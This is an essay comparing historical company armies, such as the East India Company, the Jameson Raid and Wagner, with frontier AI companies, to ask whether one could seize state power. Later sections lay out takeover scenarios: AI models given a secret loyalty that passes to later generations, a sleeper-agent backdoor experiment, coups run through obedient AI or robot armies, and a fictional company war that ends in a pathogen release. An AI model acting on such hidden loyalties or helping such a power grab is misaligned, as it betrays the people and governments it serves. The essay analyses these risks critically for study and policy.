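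### How Parliament took the army away

The East India Company's soldiers were in India, but its directors, most of its shareholders and its creditors were in Britain, where they were subject to Parliament. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year. Then a famine killed perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people, military costs rose, and after a banking crisis in 1772 the Company asked the government for financial help.

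Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million in 1773 and passed the Regulating Act, which created a governor-general for Bengal and gave the government a say in who held the post. The directors protested that they would rather do without the money, but gave way. The prime minister, Lord North, avoided the question of who owned Bengal. An Act of 1784 went further by setting up a board of six commissioners to supervise the Company's rule and forbidding the Company to pursue schemes of conquest.

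Neither Act stopped the wars. A letter to India and its reply took about ten months, long enough for officials there to start a war and make peace. Most of the conquests that produced the army of 200,000 came after 1784, some under governors-general whom ministers had chosen. The House of Commons impeached one former governor-general, Warren Hastings, but the House of Lords acquitted him in 1795 after a trial that began in 1788.

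Parliament made more progress when the Company's charter came up for renewal, usually every twenty years. In 1813 it ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India. In 1833 it stopped the Company from trading altogether. The Company kept its army and governed India on the Crown's behalf, and its shareholders' dividends came from Indian taxes.

A mutiny in the Company's own army ended the arrangement. In May 1857 sepoys at Meerut, north of Delhi, mutinied, and most of the Company's Bengal Army soon followed. British troops and loyal Indian soldiers took more than a year to defeat the revolt, and hundreds of thousands of people died. In 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territory and troops to the Crown. The following year thousands of the Company's European soldiers protested because nobody had asked them about the transfer or offered them the bonus that new recruits received, but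 they had no wish to fight for the Company. About 10,000 took their discharge and went home. The Company closed in 1874.

Dalrymple concludes that states can master corporations, but notes that Parliament took 85 years to master this one. The Company's main defence in all that time was its influence in London. About 40 per cent of members of Parliament owned its shares, according to DT Next. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) describes a bribery scandal in 1693 and a bill of 1783 that would have replaced the Company's government with a council chosen by ministers. The House of Lords rejected the bill, and the ministry fell with it. The directors could not realistically have used the army against Parliament, because they would have had to bring it past the Royal Navy, under British officers whose families lived in Britain.

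### The Dutch company

In 1602 the Dutch parliament merged several competing traders into the Dutch East India Company (VOC), partly to fight Spain and Portugal, and let it build forts, hire soldiers and sign treaties. At its height the company had 40 large warships and 10,000 soldiers, according to Fair Observer's *Corporate Power From Armies and Cannons to AI*. In 1621 its troops killed, enslaved or drove out most of the inhabitants of the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, to secure a monopoly on nutmeg.

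The VOC could also obstruct its own government. It worked against Dutch attempts to make peace with Portugal, Marcuzzi and Terzi report, and after its officials killed English traders on Ambon in 1623, it resisted a settlement for decades, although England and the Netherlands had enemies in common. But the company never found a source of revenue comparable to Bengal. Its governing costs rose while its income from trade fell, and it was effectively bankrupt when the Dutch state took it over in 1795.

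### The Jameson Raid

In southern Africa, a chartered company used its own men to try to overthrow a recognised government. The British South Africa Company received its charter, modelled on the East India Company's, in 1889. Its founder, the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes, became prime minister of Britain's Cape Colony a year later. The company's police were effectively soldiers. In 1893 the company conquered the Ndebele kingdom, in what is now Zimbabwe, with a few hundred men and some machine guns.

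Rhodes next targeted the South African Republic, or Transvaal, a state founded by Dutch-speaking Boers. The discovery of gold there had drawn in many foreigners, mostly British, who paid much of the tax but had little chance of voting. Rhodes conspired with wealthy Johannesburg residents, later known as the Reform Committee, who included his brother Frank. The plan was for them to smuggle in rifles and start an uprising. Leander Starr Jameson, who administered the company's territory, would then ride in from the border, supposedly to protect British women and children.

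The conspirators in Johannesburg had fewer rifles than they wanted and could not agree whether to fight under the British flag, so they asked Jameson to wait. He crossed the border anyway on 29 December 1895 with about 500 company police. His men failed to cut the telegraph line to Pretoria, the capital, so the government knew he was coming. Jameson ignored orders from Britain's high commissioner in the Cape to turn back. On 2 January 1896 Boer forces under Piet Cronjé surrounded him at Doornkop, a few hours' ride from Johannesburg, and he surrendered. The raiders had 18 dead and 40 wounded, and the Boers had four dead and five wounded.

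The punishments were uneven. Paul Kruger, the Transvaal's president, handed Jameson over to Britain. A court there sentenced him to 15 months in prison for organising an attack on a friendly state, but he served less than half of that because of ill health. A court in Pretoria sentenced four leaders of the Reform Committee to death, but Kruger let them go for £25,000 each. Rhodes resigned as prime minister of the Cape and gave up his seat on the company's board, though he was back on the board by 1898. Jameson took the same office in 1904, becoming prime minister of the Cape.

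The company kept its charter, but Britain put its police under an imperial officer. The raid had also stripped the company's territory of police, and in March 1896 the Ndebele rose against the company, which needed imperial troops to help put down the rising. Britain later conquered the Transvaal in the war of 1899 to 1902, using more than 400,000 soldiers.

Jameson's plan was only a little more reckless than Clive's. Both men led small forces against much larger ones and relied on help from inside. But Clive's helpers included commanders of the enemy's army, who could win the battle for him by doing nothing. Jameson's were mostly businessmen, and the Boer riders who stopped him had no part in the plot.

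### Why governments stopped licensing private war

Historians and political scientists disagree about why states gave companies these powers and then took them back. Phillips and Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire*, argue that European rulers created "company-states" because they wanted more power overseas than they could pay for. The Asian Review of Books' review calls the result empire on the cheap, paid for by private capital, and notes that only the English and Dutch companies did at all well. Blumlo, in *Review of Outsourcing Empire*, explains that the arrangement made sense to people who did not yet draw a firm line between public office and private business. From the late eighteenth century, people drew that line more firmly, and states became strong enough to do the companies' work themselves. The companies' costs also rose, a factor that the Independent Institute's review of the book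 stresses.

Philip Stern's *The Company-State* (2011) shows that the directors already thought of the Company as a government in the seventeenth century, well before Plassey, where the usual story has a trading firm stumbling into government. In 1689 they wrote to Bombay that raising revenue should concern their officials as much as trade did. On this account, the Company had the ambition early but waited about 70 years for an Indian state weak enough to let it succeed, which fits well with its defeat in 1686.

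Janice Thomson's *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994) puts more weight on relations between states. Rulers liked private violence because they could share the proceeds if it worked and disown it if it failed. In 1622 the East India Company helped Persia take the port of Hormuz from Portugal, with which England was at peace. James I did not punish the Company, but he and his favourite, the Duke of Buckingham, took £10,000 each. But such ventures could drag a state into wars it did not want. During the nineteenth century, governments began to hold each other responsible for any armed force that set out from their territory, and they could no longer avoid blame by disowning it. Britain's embarrassment over Jameson is a late example.

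Srivastava argues that Parliament also acted because the directors, after the conquest of Bengal, stopped describing their powers as a privilege from the Crown and began to claim them as their own right. Parliament could tolerate a badly run company more easily than a second sovereign in London. Phillips and Sharman give more weight to misrule. The timing supports them, at least for the first Act, because the government stepped in when the Company needed money, and the directors talked most about their rights in 1773, when they were already fighting the Act. The directors' claim may have been as much a response to regulation as a cause of it.

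If Phillips and Sharman are right, companies lose their armies when states can manage without them. This is reassuring only as long as today's governments can do their own fighting and governing.

### Hired guns and other people's armies

Companies without charters have used force too, usually with less independence. In 1892 Carnegie Steel locked out its workers at Homestead, Pennsylvania, and hired some 300 agents from the Pinkerton detective agency to retake the plant. The agents arrived by barge on 6 July. Armed workers and townspeople fought them for most of the day, and about ten people died before the Pinkertons surrendered. Six days later some 8,500 members of the state militia marched in, and the company reopened the mill under their protection with replacement workers. Carnegie Steel won the dispute because the governor sent troops after its hired men had failed. Congress responded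 in 1893 with a law, still in force, that forbids the federal government to hire Pinkerton agents.

Pennsylvania's mine owners had a more durable arrangement, which lasted more than sixty years. From the 1860s the state let railways, and then coal and iron companies, pay for their own police officers. The company chose the men and the governor commissioned them, for a fee of a dollar each. The Coal and Iron Police guarded mines, evicted strikers' families from company houses and broke up union meetings. In 1929 three officers beat a miner, John Barcoski, to death. Governor Gifford Pinchot ended the force in 1931 by cancelling the officers' commissions, and the legislature abolished the system a few years later.

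Money and a few hired fighters have worked better against a weak government. In 1910 Honduras had a tiny army and heavy debts. Late that year Samuel Zemurray, an American banana trader who wanted land and tax exemptions there, paid for a ship, guns and a band of mercenaries to restore a former president, Manuel Bonilla. The American government disapproved and had agents watching the group in New Orleans, but the plotters slipped away and within weeks had taken the main ports of the north coast. The sitting president gave up office in talks that American diplomats arranged, Bonilla won the election that followed, and Zemurray got his concessions.

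By 1954 Zemurray's business had merged into the United Fruit Company, which owned more land in Guatemala than anyone else. President Jacobo Árbenz had expropriated much of the land it was not farming and offered compensation based on the low value the company had declared for tax. This time the company lobbied in Washington instead of raising a force. The CIA armed a few hundred Guatemalan exiles under Carlos Castillo Armas, supplied aircraft and broadcast reports of a much bigger invasion. Fearing that American troops would come next, Guatemala's officers would not fight, and Árbenz resigned on 27 June.

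Historians still argue about how much United Fruit's lobbying mattered, since the Eisenhower administration itself feared communism in the region. Five days after Árbenz resigned, the same administration sued the company under antitrust laws, and it eventually had to give up part of its business. United Fruit had benefited from the American government's force but could not direct it.

Wagner, a Russian private military company (a firm that sells armed services, usually to governments), is the modern case of such a force turning on its own state. Its head, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had made money from catering contracts with the Kremlin. Private military companies were illegal in Russia, but the government used Wagner in Syria and Africa and then in Ukraine, for which Prigozhin recruited tens of thousands of prisoners. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered all such groups to sign contracts with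 it by 1 July, which would have ended his control of Wagner.

On 23 June Prigozhin, who claimed to have 25,000 men, announced a march to remove the ministry's leaders. By morning his fighters had taken the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don without a serious fight. A column drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, shooting down several aircraft on the way. Few soldiers tried to stop them, and hardly any joined them. That evening Prigozhin accepted a deal through Belarus's president and turned back. He died two months later in a plane crash. His fighters had to join the regular forces, go home or move to Belarus.

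Wagner was able to get closer to a capital city than any AI company could today because the Russian state had armed it. Putin said afterwards that the government had paid Wagner about 86 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, in the year before the mutiny. Prigozhin, Wagner's owner, also depended on the army for ammunition. The state had delegated force to Wagner, and Prigozhin tried to keep it after the state asked for it back. The mutiny lasted about a day, but the column met so little resistance on the ground that it would have frightened most governments.

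### Do the old conditions hold for AI companies?

The companies that kept armies for a long time operated far from home, among weak or divided local states, and with their own government's permission. The East India Company also taxed the land it took, which let its army grow. All of these companies needed their soldiers to obey, and they were in trouble when soldiers refused.

Distance is the condition that AI companies most plainly lack. Company officials in Calcutta could fight a war before London had answered their last letter, whereas Lutnick's order reached Anthropic on a Friday afternoon and took effect the same night. But government officials know little about what a company does with the models it keeps for itself, and OpenAI needed months to discover some of what its own agents had done. A company could use that gap in knowledge to prepare something in secret, though several thousand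 soldiers would be harder to hide.

A frontier AI company that tried to copy Zemurray would also face a strong state, since its home government has the strongest armed forces in the world, or perhaps the second strongest in China's case. It might do better in a small, poor country where it had built data centres, but controlling such a country would not give it control of the United States.

Charters let the early trading companies use force. State laws against private armies do nearly the opposite, and military contracts, however large, do not let a company wage war on its own account. *Digital Sovereigns* (2025) compares the VOC's monopoly and military protection with Amazon's government contracts. Both are forms of state support, but the VOC could also sign treaties and attack islands. Marcuzzi and Terzi make a better argument for continuity. They note that governments were reluctant to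 restrain their trading companies because a foreign rival might benefit. They expect similar reluctance to restrain SpaceX because of competition with China, and think the same may apply to AI. That reluctance could lead a government to overlook a great deal, and perhaps one day to license things it now forbids.

Marcuzzi and Terzi concede that outer space has no inhabitants to conquer or tax, but say that this does not affect how companies gather power. They may be right about market power and political influence. But the lack of inhabitants matters a great deal for coercive force, because the East India Company paid for its army through conquest and taxation.

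AI companies could pay for an army without taxing a territory, as the East India Company taxed Bengal. Amazon could afford 20,000 soldiers out of its ordinary budget, while neither Clive's company nor Rhodes's could have paid for that many from trade alone. But AI companies also lack the old motive for having an army. The East India Company's soldiers brought in revenue, or at least its directors hoped they would, while an AI company's soldiers would be an enormous expense and would protect nothing the police don't already protect for free. A company would want them only if it expected to break with the state, or if its leaders wanted power for its own sake.

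Several writers pass over this when they compare AI companies with the East India Company. The political scientist Allison Stanger argues that technology firms are quickly repeating colonisation, and Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025) summarises her parallel between the Company's gradual takeover of India and DOGE's rapid spread through the American government. In her essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which The Jackpot's *The AI Raj* reposts, data centres and algorithms replace trading posts and private armies. They could replace the trading posts but not the armies, because a data centre cannot force anyone to pay. A tax collector in Bengal had soldiers behind him, and even DOGE's staff reportedly had to threaten to call federal marshals.

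The designer Indy Johar, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Company-State*, describes the difference more carefully. He says today's corporations mostly do not govern territory or levy taxes, but they control systems on which governments depend, and this power is spread over many firms instead of belonging to one chartered company. ThePrint warns that competition between AI companies could intensify their struggle for power with each other and the state. So far, competition has mostly helped the state, as it did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

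Dalrymple, a leading historian of the Company, wrote in 2019 that today's companies thankfully had no private armies. He now calls that the conclusion "of a more innocent age", because Musk's decisions about Starlink have affected a war. Yet he accepts that technology companies have no standing armies and have not conquered territory. *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint*, a Common Dreams report on his essay, also identifies an army as a power they lack. If Parliament could take India from a company with 200,000 soldiers, a government should find it easier to take power from a company with none. But Parliament needed 85 years and a catastrophe to do it, and AI is developing much faster than that.

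AI might entirely remove a company's need for soldiers who obey. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations* that a company with a few months' lead could widen it enormously once AI does most AI research. If it kept its best systems to itself, it might quickly develop weapons that threatened the American military. Such a company would not need distant territory or a charter, and it would have no sepoys who might mutiny.

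The chartered companies offer little evidence about a lead of that size, because their own leads were much smaller. The East India Company had better drill and firearms, but Indian rulers copied them within a generation. The Marathas, who ruled much of central India, hired European officers to train their infantry, and Mysore's army inflicted some of the worst defeats the Company suffered. An AI company would have to improve its weapons faster than rivals could copy them, or keep them secret until it had built them in large numbers.

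## Could a company gain force by working with a government?

A company that can't build an army might be able to use an existing one. United Fruit benefited from the CIA's force in 1954 but couldn't direct it, and AI companies that work with armed forces are mostly in the same position. They can sell tools to armed forces, operate systems for them, use force that a government delegates to them, or ally with a head of government, and these arrangements give them very different amounts of control.

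| Relation | Who gives the orders | Who can switch the system off | What the firm keeps if the relation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling tools | Military officers | The armed forces, and the firm too if the tool runs on its servers | Its money, staff and technology |
| Operating systems | Military officers, through software that the firm maintains | The armed forces, though they may need months to replace it, and the firm if it has access | The same, plus know-how that the armed forces may lack |
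| Delegated force | The firm's managers, within rules that the state sets | The state, by withdrawing permission | Buildings, equipment and trained staff, but no right to use force |
| Alliance with a head of government | The head of government, at least formally | Each partner may be able to stop the other | Whatever it controls by then, which could be a great deal or nothing |

Officers who plan a raid with a company's chatbot still take their orders from a general. If the company told them to arrest the president, they would probably report it. But a defence contract gives the company a role inside an armed organisation, and that could become dangerous if the organisation depended on the company too much or trusted it when it shouldn't.

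### What the companies sell

The Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI companies are fairly small. In June and July 2025 it signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for up to $200 million each, though it can spend much less.

Palantir, which makes software for analysing data, has much bigger contracts, including one for work that Google gave up. Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to use AI to find objects in drone footage. Google worked on it, but after thousands of its employees protested, the company said in June 2018 that it would not renew its contract. The project continued without Google's engineers and technology, and Palantir took over much of the work.

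In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the resulting Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations (Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling from $480 million to about $1.3 billion. In August 2025 the US Army combined dozens of its Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

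Four of the industry's current and former executives also joined the US Army Reserve as lieutenant colonels in June 2025: Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Kevin Weil of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's research chief. They belong to a new unit, Detachment 201, and advise the Army on technology for about 120 hours a year.

These four command nobody, although a lieutenant colonel often commands a battalion of several hundred soldiers. On duty they must obey superior officers and military law, so their commissions give the Army more authority over them than they have over the Army. They may get to know generals who influence contracts, and it is reasonable to worry about conflicts of interest. But they could use those contacts to stage a coup only if the generals were willing to commit treason.

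### Maven in the Iran war

Maven combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data for commanders and helps them choose and approve targets faster. Its biggest test so far was the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September.

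Palantir's Shyam Sankar told CBS in October that one person can now plan a day of 1,000 strikes in four hours, work that used to take 50 people two weeks (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Assuming 40-hour weeks, that cuts 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar sells the system, so the figure may be generous, but even a much smaller saving would matter for a power grab, because fewer planners means fewer people who might notice an illegal order and refuse to carry it out or tell a journalist.

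Claude was reportedly part of Maven when the war began, the day after Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The military used it to sort and analyse information. Sankar denies that AI picks targets and says people run the targeting process. Dario Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Anthropic had supplied a tool for a war without controlling how the military used it or knowing how much it contributed to any particular strike.

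### Replacing Claude and replacing Maven

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became an unplanned test of removing a supplier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake. By 10 September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, and the Maven work had moved months earlier. The department now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. It also uses open-weight models, which it can run without the developer's help.

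Sankar said that the change had no operational impact. Both he and Michael had reasons to make it sound easy, since Palantir sells the ability to switch between models and the Pentagon was in court against Anthropic. However, the BBC, as relayed in Korean by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, reported that the Pentagon missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems. Even so, the Pentagon removed its main AI model in about seven months, partly during a war.

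Replacing Maven would probably be harder. It has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make it a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the defence budget. The military may therefore come to depend less on the company that makes the best model than on the company whose software connects the models to everything else. That company is currently Palantir, which does not make frontier models.

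Who can switch a system off also depends on where it runs. James Mazol, another senior Pentagon official, said at the conference Harper covered that the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. It wants Congress to fund data centres that the government owns and contractors operate. The government would control the buildings and the power supply but would still need the contractors' staff to keep the systems working.

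### Prison companies and private hackers

Private prison companies are a better example of a company with force than defence contractors that supply software. Guards at firms such as GEO Group and CoreCivic lock people up, search them and restrain them every day. Company managers give the guards their daily orders, but the state decides who goes to prison and when they leave.

In January 2021 President Biden ordered the Justice Department not to renew its contracts with private prisons, which then held about 14,000 federal inmates. The firms complained, but they handed over the prisoners as the contracts ran out, the last in November 2022. They kept many of their buildings and went on holding immigration detainees, whom the order did not cover. The firms could seek federal prison contracts again only after an election returned Trump to office, and he cancelled the order on his first day in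 2025.

Britain took back a prison more abruptly. The security firm G4S ran Birmingham prison from 2011. During a riot in December 2016, its staff lost control of much of the building, and specialist teams from the public prison service had to retake it. In August 2018, after inspectors found widespread violence and drug use, the government took over the prison, at first for six months and then permanently. G4S had a 15-year contract, but its guards could not have kept the prison once ministers wanted it back, and they did not appear to want to.

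A state can still find it hard to take back force it has delegated if it has nobody else to do the work. Biden's order took almost two years to carry out, partly because the prisoners had to go somewhere. The problem can get much worse when a state gives a company heavy weapons and tens of thousands of fighters, as Wagner's mutiny showed. Prison companies have neither, and the police and soldiers around them are far stronger than their guards.

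Some American politicians want to delegate force in cyberspace as well. A company that breaks into an attacker's computers is usually committing a crime. A bill that Representative Tom Graves introduced in 2017 would have let companies enter other people's networks for limited purposes, such as identifying an attacker, after telling the FBI. Congress did not pass it. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed using letters of marque against foreign cybercriminals. These licences once let private ships capture enemy merchant vessels, and the Constitution still allows Congress to grant them.

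A state could revoke a hacking licence as easily as a prison contract, but while a prison firm would be left with an empty building, a hacking firm would keep its tools, its trained staff and whatever it had learned about other people's networks. A frontier AI company might gain little technical ability from a licence, because its models can already find and exploit software flaws, but it would gain a lawful reason to practise on real targets. Officials would also struggle to check that it attacked only approved targets.

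### Would the army come to depend on one company?

All this assumes that a government could manage without the company. Cotra questions that assumption in a June 2026 essay for Planned Obsolescence. She writes that police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, and will similarly need AI to deal with people who use AI. Software developers already need it to find and repair flaws before attackers use AI to find them. Auditors may need it to detect automated fraud, and police may need drones if criminals can send intelligent drones to kill people. Eventually, every army would depend on AI for protection against other armies' AI.

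As long as several companies sell similar models, a state can depend on AI without depending on any one supplier. Cotra accepts that the leading companies are within a few months of each other and that their models are fairly interchangeable. The way the Pentagon replaced Claude is consistent with this. She expects this to change if AI takes over most AI research and greatly speeds it up.

A simple calculation (not Cotra's) shows why a small lead could become so valuable. If some measure of capability doubles every D months, a company that is L months ahead is 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival by that measure. With a doubling time of one year, a three-month lead makes the company about 1.2 times as capable. If the doubling time fell to half a month, the same lead would make it 64 times as capable. Chip shortages could slow the leader, and rivals could copy or steal its advances, so the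 real gap might be much smaller.

Cotra argues that if one company had a large enough lead, only its own AI could defend against its AI. Police and armed forces would then have to rely on a supplier from which they might need protection. If the company's systems followed its chief executive instead of the chain of command, the result would resemble a government run by foreign double agents. In response, she proposes new legal duties for AI companies.

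Jake Steckler, a former military company commander, thinks armed forces are very unlikely to hand over that much control. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) is mainly about AI systems that try to take power for themselves. But it quotes Cotra's prediction of full dependence, and its objections apply just as well to a company that wanted to use AI systems to take power.

The American military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Its aircraft, tanks and guns are generally in secure places, need people to operate them and have no connection to the internet. Steckler, one of hundreds of commanders, was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of this equipment, even if they had completely controlled the internet and the power grid.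 Most of the "AI-enabled" drones in service today have human pilots, and someone has to switch them on or launch them.

Replacing all this equipment would take a long time. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler thinks AI could overcome any one of the obstacles but is unlikely to overcome all of them, especially since people would grow more wary of it in the meantime.

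This last argument is weaker if one event could remove several obstacles at once. The Iran war helped double Maven's users in about eight months, and a war against an enemy with better AI might push the military much further. But giving 50,000 people access to software is far easier than replacing thousands of helicopters. Even the software is often behind what civilians use. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents, could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home.

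Steckler and Cotra also address partly different questions. Steckler shows that most weapons would still work without AI, while Cotra worries about whether they could win. A perfectly reliable crewed helicopter may be of little use against a thousand intelligent drones. Crews also depend on information that they can't check. A pilot who would refuse to bomb parliament may obey an order to bomb a building that the software has wrongly labelled as an enemy headquarters.

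In a power grab at home, though, the army would be facing the AI company itself. If the company had no armed robots of its own, a few trucks of soldiers with rifles could occupy its offices and data centres without any help from AI. The government might hesitate to send them if the company could respond by refusing service and leaving the country defenceless against a foreign enemy. That threat would give the company's leaders a great deal of bargaining power, but carrying it out would punish the government without removing it.

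The armed forces could settle some of this disagreement by running exercises in which units fight with their AI switched off. If those units are only somewhat slower, Steckler is probably right that dependence will stay limited. If units that have AI beat them almost every time, the case for Cotra's worry becomes much stronger, regardless of which equipment remains offline.

It would also help to know how many weapons can fire without a crew, and how quickly the military can switch suppliers when no rival's model is as good. The Pentagon needed seven months to remove Claude, which is reassuring only while good substitutes exist. At the moment, Steckler's case is stronger for weapons, most of which still need people, while Cotra's is stronger for planning and intelligence, where one system already has 100,000 military users.

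### If the AI serves somebody else

A supplier would be much more dangerous if its AI had a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against those it openly serves. A government can normally cancel a contract or switch off a system once it learns that something is wrong, but it might not discover a secret loyalty until too late. The system would obey government officers during tests and ordinary operations, and turn against them only when that helped the person or group it secretly served.

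A human spy network is hard to build because each member has to be recruited and might confess. Many copies of an AI model can share the same hidden disposition, so a company would need to create it only once. In the route Forethought describes, a chief executive first replaces employees with obedient AI systems, which removes the need to persuade any engineers to join the plot. The chief executive then orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and later generations pass the loyalty on until some of them end up in military systems.

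*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) describes a similar scenario in which the loyal systems also help to remove competitors through government-ordered mergers. Losing those competitors would make the danger worse, because an army with several independent suppliers is less likely to have the same hidden fault in all its systems.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training largely failed to remove this behaviour. But the researchers knew what they had hidden, and the task was much simpler than staging a coup, so the experiment does not show that anyone could hide a complicated political loyalty from determined inspectors for years.

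A plotter would also have difficulties, because any full rehearsal could expose the loyalty. They would have to hope that it survived later training and worked the first time. The supplier may also be innocent, since an employee or a foreign intelligence service could have tampered with the model. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* lists hostile foreign governments among those who might make military AI loyal to themselves.

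The effect would depend heavily on what the AI controls. A disloyal model in a system like Maven could help someone else's coup by hiding warnings, distorting reports or leaking plans. It could not detain anyone, because people still have to carry out the orders. If the same model ran armed robots and was secretly loyal to the company's leader, that leader would have an armed force with no competing allegiance.

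### Allying with a head of government

A company's leader would not need to hide anything from the head of government if the two were working together. A president lawfully commands soldiers and police, which the company lacks, but depends on people who may refuse illegal orders. An AI company may be able to replace many of those people. In an earlier article, *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Rozenshtein argues that human limitations constrained every previous expansion of presidential power and that AI removes those limitations.

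In an example from Forethought, nobody has to be planning a coup at the outset. During a crisis with a rival power, officials rush to buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will then obey some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

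Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, go further and argue that people could lose control of their governments without a crisis or a plot. They think states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states need their labour. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute for that labour, competition pushes every institution to use it, because those that hold back lose out. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to care whether its citizens had political representation.

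This argument applies to the security forces. A ruler who needs human soldiers and police has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. A government might replace them with machines because the machines are cheaper or keep its own people out of danger. Each purchase could be lawful and sensible, but the ruler would eventually no longer have to worry about disobedience. If the same government depended on a few AI companies for revenue, it might also be reluctant to discipline them.

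Oil-rich monarchies offer some support, because several of them raise little tax from their citizens and allow them little political power. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil, so existing institutions may survive the change. However, Norway's government has always needed human police and soldiers. Control could pass to a ruler, or to AI systems that no person properly directs, and Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that it would pass to companies.

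An alliance with a ruler would be risky for a company's leader. Courts now protect the company's property from the president, but they might not after a successful coup, and the president would have the soldiers. Khodorkovsky's fate shows what a businessman can then expect. The chief executive might ask to share command, or secretly make the army's AI loyal to the company. A president who foresaw this would have good reason to take over the company first. A reader called Linch, replying to Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation of AI companies is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Trump and Musk's alliance broke down publicly within months, though much less was at stake than permanent control of a country.

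### Estimates from November 2026

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), written for Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. Heads of government figure in most of that risk. In the two likeliest scenarios, an authoritarian state pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company.

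Routes involving an AI company's leader come to only about 8 per cent. The main reason given for this low figure is that a company has to get past its own government, whose officials can see it becoming too powerful and have the means to stop it. The figure therefore apparently leaves out alliances with a head of government.

Both figures assume that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that the alignment problem is solved, meaning that AI systems reliably do what the people who control them intend. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that both conditions would hold would cut the figures to about 12 and 4 per cent, then add any risk that remained if either condition failed.

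The estimates are largely one author's judgement. They combine gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, and their ranges are wide. The model can help check whether the guesses are consistent, but it cannot make them much more accurate. The ranking deserves more weight than the percentages, since an ally who already commands an army removes the obstacle that has stopped most companies. The low figure for companies acting alone depends on officials noticing the danger in time, which they might not if a company kept its best systems secret.

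## Could a company build its own force from robots and drones?

Self-built force is force that a company makes for itself without a state's permission, such as armed robots and drones. A company that had it would not need an allied president, or officers willing to break the law, to seize power. No frontier AI company has any today, but several writers think advanced AI could let one acquire it quickly.

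### From research to weapons

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Three work only if the state has already armed its own forces with autonomous weapons. In the fourth, a "rapid, secret build-out of military force", the plotters make the weapons themselves.

The scenario begins, like Cotra's argument, with one company pulling far ahead because AI does its AI research. Its systems go on to automate other research and then, through robots, physical work. The company takes in trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. Its chief executive then switches part of that industry to making weapons, which are ready before the government can react.

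In Forethought's example, the company has already replaced all its employees when the government tries to break it up as a monopoly. The chief executive then has the robots build an army of tiny drones. The drones "neutralise" senior officials and officers, and thousands of them patrol the capital while the chief executive takes over as head of state.

Raising a private army today would take many people and a long time, so the authorities would find out well before it could fight them. Robots that design and build other robots would remove most of the people who might talk. But only the last step in this scenario would be secret. Everyone could see the factories, because the company would be selling what they made, but outsiders wouldn't know what else the chief executive meant to do with them.

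A company might also arm itself without anyone planning a coup. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a "global civil war" between robotics companies and governments. By 2029 in their story, private robot fleets mine and manufacture enough to keep producing more robots. They can also defend company property, though people disagree about how well. Legislatures can't agree on how to regulate them. Employees come to feel the company protects them better than the state does, and those who disagree resign.

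Then foreign drones spy on one company's site. The company destroys them and, without permission, attacks drone facilities in the country that sent them. When its own government sends the police, the executives respond with a covert cyberattack. The government traces the attack and sends the army. Companies in other countries take this as a warning and fight their own governments, until one company releases a pathogen that kills most of humanity.

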